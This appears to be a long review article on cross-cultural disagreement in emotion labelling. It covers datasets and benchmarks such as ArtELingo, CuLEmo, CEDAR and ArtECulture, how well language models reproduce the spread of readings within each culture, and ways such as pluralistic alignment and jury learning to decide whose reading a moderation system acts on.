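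The choice of pictures also limits the comparison. They come from WikiArt, a website where almost 79% of the works are from countries that Mohamed and colleagues class as Western, about 0.5% from China and 0.6% from Arab countries. Chinese and Arabic annotators were therefore mostly judging art from outside their own cultures. *ArtECulture* (2026), a benchmark built partly from this dataset, adds 1,864 non-Western works with new labels to reduce the imbalance.

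*ArtECulture* keeps a picture only if each of the three culture groups has a majority emotion for it. From the original dataset, 4,928 pictures passed. If the selection started from all 51,000 pictures with five labels per language, under a tenth passed, and for most pictures at least one group had no majority emotion. Dropping these pictures gives the benchmark clear answers, but it makes people within each culture seem to agree more than they do.

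### Twenty-five more languages, nine people each

An extension of ArtELingo added labels in 25 languages, including Emakhuwa and Uzbek, for 2,000 of the pictures. Each picture has about 140 emotion labels. This breadth is unusual, but there were only 220 annotators, or about nine per language. With so few, two or three people who choose "awe" very freely could make it seem common among all speakers of a language.

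When the researchers compared how often each language's annotators used each emotion, the languages fell into two large clusters, one mostly African and one mostly Asian. The clusters may partly reflect how the annotators were recruited rather than cultural differences. An AI software company supplied the annotators for ten languages, all of them from Asia if Turkish counts. The researchers found the other annotators, including all those for the African languages, through personal networks.

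A model trained only on English, Arabic and Chinese captions predicted the emotion correctly for 37% of the captions in the extended test set. More data in those three languages lowered this to 35%, while training on the new languages raised it to 66%. Local data clearly helped, but a model that has not been trained on Hausa captions has to learn how people write about feelings in Hausa as well as what they feel.

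Quality control may also have removed some cultural differences. The most common correction was for choosing "something else" when reviewers thought the caption described one of the eight listed emotions. For six languages, including Korean, Hausa and Burmese, annotators received extra training and then chose again, so that their labels fitted the team's definitions better. Some had probably misunderstood the form, but someone whose language has a word for a feeling with no close English equivalent might also pick "something else", and this procedure would steer them towards the nearest listed emotion.

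### Faces in six countries

In *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures*, Brooks, Kim and colleagues (2024) worked with people in China, Ethiopia, India, South Africa, the US and Venezuela, and trained a network to give a separate answer for each country.

1. They showed 5,833 people photographs from a set of 4,659 faces. Each person imitated the expression in front of a webcam, then chose from 48 emotions and mental states to say what the person in the photograph was feeling and rated the strength of each choice. About 15 people per country did this for each photograph.
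2. Another 7,957 people rated the imitations made in their own country.
3. For each original photograph, the researchers averaged all the ratings within each country. This gave 48 averages for each of six countries, or 288 in total.
4. The network saw one imitation at a time and learned to predict all 288 averages, whichever country the imitator came from.
5. The researchers then gave the network the original photographs, which it had not seen in training, and compared its predictions with the ratings in each country.

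If people judge women's faces as sadder than men's, a network trained on ordinary photographs will learn this bias. In this study, randomly chosen participants imitated each photograph, so each expression appeared on many faces and only the facial movement could help the network predict the ratings.

The network also received no translations. It had to learn the Spanish and Chinese words for "anger" from the faces people labeled with them. If the two outputs responded to the same facial movements, the similarity came from the data.

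Brooks and colleagues found 28 kinds of facial movement with a reliable meaning in at least one country. For 12 of them, including those for anger, joy, pain and boredom, people in all six countries used words that were direct translations of each other. For another four, the words were very close in meaning, such as "love" in some countries and "romance" in others. Five more had consistent meanings everywhere but were not statistically significant in Ethiopia, which had the fewest participants. The researchers count all 21 as largely universal.

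The other seven varied more. People in three countries saw awkwardness in one expression, while Ethiopians saw determination and Venezuelans saw craving. Another expression meant determination in three countries but anger or joy in the others.

### What "63% preserved" means

Brooks and colleagues measured similarity across the six countries by comparing loadings, which show how strongly each kind of facial movement goes with each of the 48 words in a given country. The average loadings across all six countries explained 63% of the variation in the loadings of individual countries. The other 37% includes differences in meaning, imperfect translation and sampling error, which Brooks and colleagues don't separate.

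The cultural share is therefore at most 37% on this measure and could be much less. Sampling error must account for some of the 37%, since only 78 people rated imitations in Ethiopia, for example.

The 63% is less impressive than it sounds, though. If the average includes the country that it is used to explain, as the description suggests, it will explain something even when the countries have nothing in common. For six countries whose loadings vary equally and have an average correlation of ρ with each other,

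share explained = (1 + 5ρ) / 6

With ρ = 0, the share is still 17%. A share of 63% corresponds to a ρ of about 0.56. By this rough calculation, any two countries' loadings are clearly related but far from identical.

Translation is probably the hardest part of the 37% to remove. Participants in India, South Africa and the US all used English words, while those in the other three countries used Chinese, Amharic and Spanish. If the three English-speaking groups differed from each other as much as from the rest, translation would be an unlikely explanation. The study has the data for this comparison, but Brooks and colleagues leave separating meaning from translation to later work. (Their methods section describes a final layer with 48 × 4 outputs, which would fit one set per language, but the rest of the paper refers to 288, one set per country.) Even a shared language doesn't fully solve the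 problem, since an Indian and an American may use "awkward" for different things.

The faces may also have differed between countries. In the second stage, Ethiopians rated Ethiopian imitations and Americans rated American ones. If Ethiopians had imitated a photograph a little differently, the ratings would differ for that reason alone. Brooks and colleagues looked at the imitations and say they were very similar across countries, but showing some of the same imitations in every country would have been a stricter test. Many of the original photographs also came from searches for emotion words and situations, which tend to return clear examples. Subtle or ambiguous faces might divide countries more.

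Averaging matters most for the question of disagreement, because the network was trained on average answers from each of six countries, which don't show how answers varied within a country. If half of Venezuelans saw craving in a face and half saw awkwardness, the training target was a moderate amount of both, the same as if every Venezuelan had seen a mixture.

Most of the authors' work on this study was connected with Hume AI, a company that sells emotion-recognition models, and several of them belong to its research division. Hume AI staff also led the video study, and Cowen, a senior author of both, was also an author of GoEmotions. The company benefits if facial expressions have reliable meanings in every market. This doesn't make the findings wrong, and others can check the calculations because the summary data are public. But the three studies are weaker evidence than three independent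 confirmations would be, so a replication by researchers on the other side of the dispute would be especially valuable.

### Laughs, gasps and forty outputs

A related dataset, released by several of the same researchers, contains about 59,000 recordings of laughs, gasps, cries and other wordless sounds. The 1,702 speakers came from China, South Africa, the US and Venezuela. An average of 85 people rated each recording for ten emotions, including awe, awkwardness, fear and triumph. One task in a 2022 competition was to predict these ratings separately for each country. *The NeurIPS 2023 Machine Learning for Audio Workshop* (2024) describes this as predicting the intensity of 40 emotions, ten for each country.

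The organisers scored predictions x against average ratings y with the concordance correlation coefficient (CCC):

CCC = 2 × covariance(x, y) / [variance(x) + variance(y) + (mean(x) − mean(y))²]

It is 1 for perfect predictions and around 0 for unrelated ones. Unlike an ordinary correlation, it also falls if the predictions are too high, too low or too spread out.

*A Hierarchical Regression Chain Framework for Affective Vocal Burst Recognition* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reports first place in this task, with an average CCC of 0.60 against 0.44 for the best baseline. The system first predicts the speaker's country and the emotions for everyone together, then uses both to predict the 40 values. Its scores on the validation data differed by country.

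| Country | CCC | Speakers in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| US | 0.73 | 206 |
| South Africa | 0.65 | 244 |
| China | 0.61 | 79 |
| Venezuela | 0.59 | 42 |

Li and colleagues suggest that the model did worst on Venezuela because the fewest recordings came from there. That seems plausible, although South Africa had more speakers than the US but a lower score. Noisier ratings would also lower a country's score, because an average rating is harder to predict when it comes from fewer raters or from raters who agree less.

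A second entry, described in *Self-Supervised Attention Networks and Uncertainty Loss Weighting for Multi-Task Emotion Recognition* (Karas, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues, 2022), scored 0.62 on the 40 outputs with a combination of models. Karas and colleagues don't explain how this relates to the ranking that Li and colleagues report. The same combination scored 0.74 on a separate task with ten outputs for all countries together. Li and colleagues had a similar gap between the two tasks, scoring 0.72 on the ten outputs.

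The ten shared outputs were scored against the average of all the ratings, and the 40 country-specific ones against each country's ratings. Because the two tasks had different correct answers, their scores don't show that one shared output works better. A fair comparison would score both sets of predictions against each country's ratings, but neither paper does this.

Also, neither paper makes clear whether people in every country rated every recording. If Venezuelans mostly rated Venezuelan speakers, as in the second stage of the face study, a difference between the Venezuelan and Chinese outputs could come from the recordings as much as from the listeners.

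### A synthetic voice adjusted by its listeners

A culture-specific model can predict ratings, but it can also produce speech that sounds right to a particular audience. Zhou, Atmaja and Sakti (2026) tested the second use in *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* with 30 people, ten each from China, Indonesia and Japan.

Their speech synthesiser represents an emotion as a point with two coordinates, arousal (from calm to excited) and valence (from unpleasant to pleasant). A listener hears several versions of a sentence that is meant to sound, for example, sad, and selects the best ones. The program keeps the points behind these versions and creates new ones from them:

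new point = weighted average of the selected points + a small random shift

The weights are random and add up to 1, and the possible shift shrinks with each round. Most listeners were satisfied within three rounds. Each listener did this for seven states, including anger, sadness and sleepiness, which produced an individual map of where emotions lie. The average of these maps within each group served as its cultural map.

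Fifteen of the participants then compared speech based on their own map with speech based on averages from American recordings, without knowing which was which. They preferred their own in 76% of comparisons. Another 15 people, who had not made a map, compared their culture's map with the American one. Chinese listeners preferred their culture's map 65% of the time, Indonesian listeners 70% and Japanese listeners 66%.

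The American baseline is a weak comparison because a software model estimated its values from recordings, whereas people built the cultural maps by listening to the synthesiser itself. A single map averaged over all 30 participants might have beaten it just as easily. A further test that compared the three cultural maps with each other is more informative. Listeners chose their own culture's version 65% to 70% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance.

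That is a large effect, but each culture had only five new listeners if the 15 were evenly divided. If individuals' preference rates vary with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, an average over five people has a standard error of about 9 points, however many sentences each person hears. Zhou and colleagues call these results preliminary, which seems right. All the speech was in American English with a female voice, so the study doesn't show how the same people would want sadness to sound in Japanese or Indonesian.

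### When separate outputs are worth having

Of these studies, only ArtELingo compares separate outputs for each culture with one shared output on the same labels, but its models can infer the annotator's group from the language of the caption. The face network would allow a cleaner test, because a model can't infer the rater's country from the photograph being rated. Researchers could train a second version with 48 outputs on ratings averaged over all six countries, then score both versions against each country's own ratings of new photographs. A third version, trained after shuffling participants among the countries, would show how much of any improvement came from having more outputs.

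Separate outputs won't always win this test, even if cultures differ. Suppose that n people in each country rate an item. Let σ² be the variance of ratings among people in the same country, and τ² the variance of the true country averages. A country's own average has an expected squared error of σ²/n. The pooled average over K equally large groups has less random error but ignores the country's difference from the others:

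error of the pooled average = τ²(1 − 1/K) + σ²/(Kn)

Comparing the two, the country's own average is more accurate only if

n > σ²/τ²

If ratings on a scale from 0 to 100 have a standard deviation of 20 points within each country, and the true country averages have a standard deviation of 5, then σ²/τ² = 400/25 = 16. With fewer than 16 people per country, the pooled average estimates each country's reading of that item better than the country's own average does, even though the countries differ. ArtELingo aimed for five people per language. A network can do somewhat better because it learns from many similar items at once, but only if the country differs from the others in the same way on all of them.

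## Do language models give a culture's emotional reading when told the country?

The networks in the face and voice studies needed ratings from every country they covered. A general language model might not need them, because a user can write "You live in Ethiopia" before asking how a situation would feel. Demographic prompting of this kind looked unpromising for offensiveness, but that evidence concerned gender, age, race and education, not country.

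A model told the country could succeed by giving the most common reading there, which for "You finally made it on time" is amusement in country A and anger in country B. It could also succeed by reproducing the spread of readings within the country, such as 86% amusement and 14% anger in country A. Most cross-cultural tests measure only the most common reading.

### Pride and shame in GPT-3

In *Multilingual Language Models are not Multicultural*, Havaldar, Singhal and colleagues (2023) tested whether OpenAI's GPT-3 reflects known psychological differences in how Americans and Japanese people express pride and shame. They gave the model sentences such as "I received an award in front of my coworkers. I feel …" in English and Japanese, and measured the probability it gave to words like "proud" and "ashamed". They expected pride to be more probable in English and shame in Japanese, but found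 no consistent pattern across six scenarios.

This result is now mainly of historical interest. The only cue to the culture was the language. Word probabilities also depend on how common a word is and how many pieces the model splits it into, so they are hard to compare between English and Japanese.

### The same 400 situations in six countries

In *CULEMO*, Belay, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) asked people in the UAE, the US, Germany, Ethiopia, India and Mexico about the same 400 situations, such as not tipping a waiter or having a guest leave food on their plate. The researchers collected the situations in English, and native speakers checked machine translations into the other five languages. At least five people per country chose from joy, fear, sadness, anger, guilt and neutral.

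The majority labels of two countries matched for 29% of situations at the lowest (Germany and India) and 55% at the highest (the UAE with either Ethiopia or Germany). The 55% for Germany and the UAE overstates their agreement, because the label was "neutral" for 87% of situations in Germany and 58% in the UAE. At those rates, both labels would be "neutral" for about 50% of situations even if they were unrelated.

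The German labels are also odd because the majority was neutral about getting into medical school and about parents arranging a marriage without asking. Germans may be reserved about such questions, but workers who click "neutral" without reading would produce the same labels. Belay and colleagues don't compare random groups from the same country, so the benchmark can't show how much of the difference between countries depends on which few people answered.

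The tested models date from 2023 and 2024. The table gives the accuracy of GPT-4 (April 2024 version) against each country's majority labels.

| Country | English prompt, no country | English prompt, country named | Local language, no country | Local language, country named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US | 58% | 60% | – | – |
| UAE | 55% | 55% | 46% | 48% |
| Germany | 46% | 51% | 45% | 50% |
| Ethiopia | 48% | 54% | 27% | 29% |
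| India | 37% | 40% | 41% | 40% |
| Mexico | 63% | 64% | 64% | 65% |

Naming the country in an English prompt raised GPT-4's score by just under three percentage points on average. It raised the scores of Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3 Opus by nearly four points, but lowered the smaller Gemma-2-9B's score for all six countries. With 400 questions, each score has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so many of the individual changes could be due to chance.

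Belay and colleagues describe larger gains for prompts in the local language, including 21 points for GPT-4 in Hindi and 9 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in Amharic, but their tables show small losses in both cases (from 41% to 40%, and from 53% to 49%). The two reported gains are probably a mistake, because they exactly equal the difference between the emotion scores when the prompt named no country and the scores on an easier task, which had only positive, negative and neutral as answers.

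The published examples suggest why naming the country had so little effect. In six of the seven examples, GPT-4 gave the same emotion for all six countries. It predicted that people in all six would feel guilt about not tipping, although the majority in Germany and the UAE felt nothing in particular.

The prompt's language mattered more, at least for Amharic, where GPT-4 was 25 points less accurate than in English. Some of these gaps probably have little to do with culture. Ministral-8B scored 61% for the UAE in English and 6% in Arabic, which looks more like difficulty with the Arabic instructions than a lack of information about the UAE.

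The best model scored 72% for Germany, below the 87% that always answering "neutral" would score. For the UAE, the best score was 61%, against 58% for always answering "neutral".

### Stories chosen because cultures might differ

CuLEmo includes situations that feel much the same everywhere. Dai, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Tears or Cheers?*, tried to leave these out. Their benchmark, CEDAR, appeared in January 2026 and covers Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Japanese, Spanish and Swahili. They built it in four steps:

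1. GPT-4.5 turned material about customs, morals and everyday life into about 42,000 short stories, each with a question about how a character feels.
2. Three language models predicted the emotion in every language. The researchers kept a story if the models mostly agreed within a language but their predictions differed between languages. About 7,000 stories passed this and other filters.
3. From each group of similar stories, they picked the one whose predicted emotions varied most between languages. This left 1,166 stories, and a similar process produced another 400 with pictures.
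4. At least five native speakers of each language chose from 14 emotions.

People labeled the stories, but only after models had filtered them. If no model predicted that Swahili speakers would read a situation differently, step 2 would probably have dropped the story, so the benchmark can't measure how often models miss a cultural difference altogether. It also treats each language as one culture, which groups Mexico with Spain.

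Dai and colleagues report very high human agreement, with a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.69 and 0.93. But they measured it by having two extra people per language label a sample of items and comparing their answers with the finished labels. This tests whether the majority answer is stable, and is only weak evidence of how much the original annotators agreed with each other.

Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest average accuracy on the text stories (47%), just ahead of GPT-4o. Both models date from 2024 or 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 62% in English but only 30% in Japanese. Japanese speakers chose embarrassment for 326 of the 1,166 stories, compared with 166 for English speakers. Always answering "embarrassment" would score 28% in Japanese, almost as high as Claude. In Japanese, the models typically predicted embarrassment and sadness about 20 percentage points less often than people chose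 them. This is clearer evidence of a gap than the GPT-3 test because it compares the models' answers with those of Japanese speakers.

Prompting in the local language didn't reliably help here either. On the Japanese stories with pictures, Gemma 3 27B was 30% accurate with Japanese prompts, 44% with English ones and 39% with Arabic ones. Dai and colleagues suggest that matching the prompt's language to the culture may bring out stereotypes. A simpler explanation is that the model follows English instructions better, but the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

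### Artworks and the models of 2026

The most recent scores come from *ArtECulture* (August 2026), which reuses pictures from ArtELingo and asks models which of nine emotions English, Chinese or Arabic speakers would feel. Three native speakers labelled each newly added picture, and two more joined if there was no majority. The benchmark then dropped a third of the 2,783 new pictures because at least one group still had no majority emotion.

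All three groups had the same majority emotion for only 14% of the pictures, and three different ones for 20%. Chance-corrected agreement was about 0.31 between individuals within a group and 0.09 between the groups' majority labels. *ArtECulture* presents this contrast as confirmation that the cultures differ. It is probably some evidence of that, but the selection exaggerates the contrast by raising agreement only within groups.

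The table gives accuracy on the test pictures, about 680 per group. The last row is the average share of annotators who chose their own group's majority emotion.

| | English | Chinese | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 59% | 51% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59% | 51% | 33% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 42% | 32% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 58% | 39% | 38% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, trained on the benchmark's labels | 67% | 77% | 62% |
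| Individual annotators | 71% | 76% | 70% |

When told only which culture to consider, the 2026 models named the majority emotion much less accurately than an ordinary member of the group did, especially for Arabic speakers. The human figures are slightly inflated because each person's vote helped decide the majority, but that can't explain a gap of 30 points or more. After training on the labels, Qwen was about as accurate as an individual annotator for English and Chinese.

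The prompts for these scores were in the target group's language, which lowered the Chinese results. When the researchers asked Qwen in English instead, its accuracy rose from 39% to 50% for Chinese viewers but stayed at 38% for Arabic viewers.

Another experiment, which required no training, added notes to the prompt about what things in the picture, such as a full moon or a crane, mean to the target group. A language model had written the notes from the emotion labels on the training pictures. Qwen's accuracy for Chinese viewers rose from 39% to 64% with the right notes, but it also rose to 55% with randomly chosen notes and to 54% with notes about the wrong culture. More than half of the gain didn't depend on knowing what an object means to Chinese viewers. The notes may mostly have shown the model which emotions are common answers in this dataset.

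Training on artworks also helped somewhat with CEDAR's pictures, where Qwen's accuracy across the same three languages rose from 29% to 43%. Since the two benchmarks use different pictures and questions, the model must have learned something more general than how people label paintings. It may have learned about the cultures, or only more about how people answer such questions in Chinese and Arabic.

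### A majority vote inside each country

All three benchmarks let the correct answer differ between cultures, but they set each culture's answer by majority vote. CuLEmo and CEDAR add two annotators when the first five produce no majority, and *ArtECulture* also drops pictures that still lack one. Minority readings within each culture are therefore lost, as they were in the pooled datasets.

The invented sentence would have the label "amusement" for country A. The table compares three models on many such sentences, each with an 86% to 14% split.

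| Model's answers for people in country A | Score against the majority label |
|---|---|
| Says that everyone is amused | 100% |
| Gives the shares correctly, 86% and 14% | 100%, counting its most probable answer |
| Answers as a randomly chosen resident would | 86% on average |

A model can therefore get a perfect score by stereotyping a country's people as all reacting alike. If a company used the first model to simulate a hundred residents, all hundred would be amused. The third model would simulate them more realistically but score lower.

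Minority readings are common. In CEDAR, 6,477 of the 8,162 labelled text items (79%) have a minority label that Dai and colleagues consider valid. In ArtELingo, English annotators reached a majority emotion on only 43% of pictures, and Arabic annotators on only 40%. Disagreement is also common outside cross-cultural data. In *Bayesian Spectral Emotion Transition Discovery from Multi-Annotator Disagreement*, Inoshita and Ueno (2026) report that five annotators disagreed to some extent on 73% of the lines in a set of English dialogues and had no majority on 14%.

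Dai and colleagues also rescored four models on the CEDAR text items, accepting either of the two most common emotions as correct. GPT-4o then averaged 65% instead of 47%. But three of the four models scored lower in Swahili than they had with one correct answer, which is impossible if the items and the measure stayed the same. The two sets of scores therefore aren't comparable. Accepting two answers also treats a 95% to 5% split the same as a 55% to 45% split.

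The researchers know about this limitation. Belay and colleagues write that majority voting excludes minority perspectives, Dai and colleagues say they deliberately chose situations with high consensus, and *ArtECulture* leaves labels that preserve disagreement within a group to future work.

### Three ways to get a spread of answers from one model

To test whether a model can reproduce the spread, researchers have to get a distribution out of it. They can do this in three ways, which can give different results for the same model and sentence.

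**Reading token probabilities.** A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Researchers can take the probabilities of the emotion words and rescale them to add up to 1. This needs only one run, but not every provider reveals the probabilities. Some probability may also go to words outside the list, such as "funny" instead of "amusement". If a model reasons in writing first, that reasoning often makes one answer almost certain, so a single run may not show that another would have ended differently.

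**Sampling repeated answers.** Researchers ask for one emotion many times and count the answers. The result depends on a setting called temperature, T. If p_k is the model's probability for answer k at T = 1, the probability at another temperature is

p_k(T) = p_k^(1/T) / Σ p_m^(1/T)

where the sum runs over all the possible answers. Suppose a model gives amusement 0.8 and anger 0.2. At T = 0.5, amusement rises to 0.94. At T = 2, it falls to 0.67, and near T = 0 the model says "amusement" every time. The people in country A haven't changed, so this spread can't simply stand for theirs. Small samples add noise as well. With ten answers and a true probability of 0.8, the standard error is 0.13.

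**Asking for the distribution.** Researchers can also ask the model what percentage of people in country A would choose each emotion. A single answer can then estimate the whole spread of people's responses. This estimate may not match how the model itself would answer if asked repeatedly to choose an emotion.

The wording of the question matters as much as the method. A model that knew exactly what share of people in country A feel each emotion would answer "86%" when asked how many are amused. If it were asked ten times for the most likely answer, it should say "amusement" every time, and the samples would wrongly suggest that it expects no disagreement.

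### Asking for the share works better than counting answers

In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) had models predict p, the share of annotators who said yes to a question about a text. They compared sampling the model's answers with asking it for a percentage. Their data covered hate speech, preferences between chatbot answers, and GoEmotions, which they turned into three yes-or-no questions about whether a comment expresses positive, negative or ambiguous emotion.

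They scored the predictions by the average difference between the predicted and actual shares, and by the correlation between the model's and the annotators' values of p(1 − p), where p is the share. The correlation is high if the model predicts disagreement on the texts that divided the annotators.

Asking for a percentage gave a better correlation than sampling in 95% of 120 comparisons that differed only in the method, and a smaller difference in 92.5%. Sampling was usually better at predicting the majority label. But the sampling prompts asked for the most likely human label, which, as explained above, should hide disagreement if the model answers well. Asking the model to answer as one randomly chosen annotator would have been a fairer test of sampling. Ni and colleagues did not test token probabilities, but they cite earlier work that found both token probabilities and sampling ineffective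 for this purpose.

Small models trained on human labels still did better on emotion. The table gives the correlation for DeBERTa, a relative of BERT trained on the share of annotators who gave each answer, and for the best pairing of a language model with a prompt asking for percentages.

| Emotion in the comment | DeBERTa | Best language model |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Negative | 0.53 | 0.44 |
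| Ambiguous | 0.29 | 0.18 |

Ni and colleagues also found that asking ordinary chat models to think step by step usually improved their estimates. Reasoning models from the DeepSeek-R1 series (early 2025), whose training rewards correct answers to problems such as mathematics, did worse than comparable chat models on texts that strongly divided people, with the smaller error in only 18% of 50 comparisons. The researchers read 40 cases in which the two kinds of model differed and found that the reasoning models' responses were mostly based on the assumption that everyone would apply the guidelines in the same way, while the chat models' responses took people's different backgrounds into account.

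The scores on the divisive texts mainly show that the language models were too sure of one side. The researchers had selected texts on which at least a third of annotators were in the minority, so always answering "50%" would never be off by more than 17 points, and would be off by only 10 on a three-to-two split. The models' average errors on the emotion questions were between 19 and 29 points, so this constant guess would have beaten them, although it would do badly on ordinary texts.

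### How far sampled answers are from human ones

*LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on all 28 GoEmotions labels. GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B each labelled 2,000 comments 40 times, ten times at each of four temperatures. The researchers compared the distribution of each model's answers with that of the human annotators' answers, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence on a scale from 0 to 1. They also measured how well the entropy of a model's answers tracked that of the annotators' answers.

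| Model | Divergence from annotators | Correlation of entropies |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, trained on GoEmotions | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.56 | 0.23 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59 | 0.20 |

The language models' uncertainty was only weakly related to how much people disagreed about a comment. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1, which makes answers more varied, hardly changed this relationship for GPT-5.4-mini and lowered its divergence only from 0.58 to 0.55.

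RoBERTa's lead may be inflated, because Inoshita and colleagues drew their comments from the whole of GoEmotions and don't say that they excluded the ones RoBERTa was trained on. But a correlation of 0.47 may be close to the highest possible, because human entropy is a rough estimate with only three to five annotators per comment, as Kohli's experiment showed.

Qwen3-8B had the lowest divergence of the four language models, but partly because it answered "neutral" more often than people did. Similarly, its ratings on EmoBank's five-point scales had the smallest average error because they stayed near the middle. But GPT-5.4-mini was better at ranking texts from unpleasant to pleasant (a correlation of 0.67 with human ratings, against 0.49 for Qwen3-8B).

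Inoshita and Ueno summarise this study as showing that language models reliably capture the most common label but not the shape of human uncertainty. The evidence that models reliably capture the most common label is weaker than this summary suggests. Even on comments where all annotators chose the same emotion, the models' average divergence was between 0.31 and 0.56. A model would score 0.31 if it put half its weight on the agreed emotion, and 0.55 if it put a quarter there.

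Some of this gap may come from a difference in instructions. Models were instructed to select all emotions that apply, while GoEmotions annotators ticked only those they felt reasonably confident about. A model that answers "admiration" and "joy" when every annotator ticked only "admiration" gets a divergence of 0.31, even though it included the right emotion.

How well the models matched human answers also varied a lot by emotion. The correlation was between 0.63 and 0.76 for gratitude, which people often express with "thanks", but at most 0.15 for approval. Inoshita and colleagues conclude that models do well when the text contains words that signal the emotion. Remarks like "You finally made it on time" contain no such words, and one would expect cultures to differ most in how they read them.

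Neither of these studies named a country. In their published prompt, Inoshita and colleagues did not tell the models that GoEmotions' annotators were from India. Some of the gap could therefore come from the models answering as American readers would. Adding "The annotators live in India" to the prompt would be an easy way to test this.

To test the second ability fully, researchers would ask a model for the percentages in each named country and score each country separately. CuLEmo's questions would suit this test, but its five to seven annotators per country are too few to estimate the spread of answers. With about 30 per country, sampling error would be small enough to detect the larger errors described here.

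## Whose reading should a system act on?

Even if a model gave the right percentages for every country, someone would still have to decide what to do with them. Suppose someone in an online group writes to another member, "Look who finally turned up, you old goat." Of the ten annotators from the invented example, six of the seven from country A again find the message affectionate, while the seventh and all three from country B find it insulting. The recipient may ask a chatbot about the message, and the group's moderation system may have to decide whether to hide it.

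### Six ways to use the readings

| Choice | What the system does | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Show the range | Explains that the message could be teasing or an insult | Doesn't tell a moderation system whether to hide it |
| Follow the user's past judgments | Predicts how this user would take it | Needs a record of those judgments |
| Follow the user's culture group | Answers "affectionate" in country A and "insulting" in country B | Wrong for one person in seven in country A |
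| Consult a chosen panel | Takes a vote among selected annotators | Someone has to select them |
| Ask | Asks the recipient how it felt, or the sender what they meant | Too slow for millions of messages |
| Decline to judge | Gives no answer, or passes the message to a human | The message stays up in the meantime, or disappears |

Following the user's past judgments is often the wrong choice for the chatbot. A recipient who asks what the sender meant already knows how the message sounds to them. If they usually hear teasing as an insult, a model of their judgments will confirm that reading, even if the sender comes from country A and meant it kindly. The range is more useful, perhaps with a question about how well the two people know each other. But if the recipient wants a filter that hides messages that would upset them, their past judgments are the obvious guide.

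Declining to judge is not entirely neutral. If the moderation system declines and the message stays up, the result is the same as if the system had acted on the affectionate reading. A human moderator can look at the rest of the conversation but still has to choose which reading to act on.

### Showing, steering and matching

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish three ways in which a language model can represent more than one view:

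- **Overton pluralism** means giving all the reasonable answers to a question. An answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a substantial part of the population agrees with it.
- **Steerable pluralism** means faithfully answering from a given perspective, such as that of a culture or a school of thought.
- **Distributional pluralism** means giving each answer as often as a particular population would.

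For the goat message, an Overton-pluralistic chatbot would mention both readings. A steerable one would call the message insulting when told to answer as most people in country B would. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) also counts personalisation as steering, so following a user's culture and following the user's own judgments are both steerable pluralism, but they use different evidence about the user.

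A distributionally pluralistic chatbot modelled on the ten annotators would answer "affectionate" to 60% of the people who asked and "insulting" to the other 40%. This would be a strange way to advise people, since the answer each person got would depend on chance. Sorensen and colleagues make a similar point about customer support, where a company needs predictable answers. Such a chatbot would suit a researcher who wants to simulate how a population would respond.

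Each kind also has its own risks. Showing every reading can create false balance, for example if the chatbot presents a reading held by one person in 50 as though opinion were evenly split. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each answer has. Steering can reduce a group to a stereotype, and matching a population reproduces its harmful opinions in proportion to how common they are.

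Ordinary chat training may also make distributional pluralism harder. Sorensen and colleagues tested models before and after such training, using survey questions that people in Japan, the US and Germany had answered. In every comparison, the trained model's answers were further from the human distribution. For Gemma 7B and Japan, the Jensen–Shannon distance (the square root of the divergence) rose from 0.33 to 0.51, but for GPT-3 it rose only from 0.42 to 0.43. These models are now old. Later work has also concentrated on the other kinds of pluralism. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to present several reasonable perspectives, whereas an earlier system combined the outputs of several models.

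### Choosing a jury

A moderation system has to make a single decision about each comment, even when annotators disagree. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) propose that developers openly choose whose views decide the outcome. Their example uses comments that annotators rated for toxicity from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic).

1. A model learns to predict how each annotator would rate any comment. It combines a vector for the text, a vector for the annotator and vectors for the annotator's groups, such as gender, race and political affiliation.
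2. A developer or moderator describes who should fill each seat on a jury, usually of 12. One seat might go to a Black woman and another to any conservative.
3. For a new comment, the program randomly draws annotators who fit the descriptions and predicts their ratings.
4. It averages these ratings. If the task has yes-or-no answers, it takes a majority vote instead.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 with 100 different juries and uses the median result. It also reports how often the juries differed.

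Suppose a jury for the goat message has five seats, three for country A and two for country B, and the model predicts everyone's answer correctly. Both people from country B say "insulting", so the verdict depends on whether the one person from country A who agrees with them gets a seat. The chance of that is 3 in 7, so about 43% of juries would vote "insulting". The other 57% would vote "affectionate", and the system would leave the message up. If one seat moved from country A to country B, every jury would vote "insulting".

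Gordon and colleagues' program can search for such a change automatically. Let p_k be the number of seats for group k now and p*_k the number after the change. The program finds the whole numbers that reverse the decision, keep the jury the same size and minimise

Σ (p_k − p*_k)²

A user whose message was removed could then see how much the decision depended on who was on the jury. The jury's make-up can also vary with the topic, for example by giving women more seats when a comment is about women.

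To test the idea, Gordon and colleagues asked 18 content moderators to design juries for a hypothetical platform, and could analyse 16 of the juries. These juries included 2.9 times as many non-White jurors as the original annotator pool, which was 74% White. On average, the juries changed 13.6% of a standard classifier's decisions. Annotators disagreed more often about the changed comments than about the others (46.4% of pairs against 37.2%).

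The choice of jurors doesn't explain all of the 13.6%, because the standard classifier is a different model, and two models will disagree about some borderline comments whoever is on the jury. A better comparison would use the jury model on both sides, with juries that match the original pool as the baseline. The study also can't show that the changed decisions were better, because there was no agreed answer to check them against.

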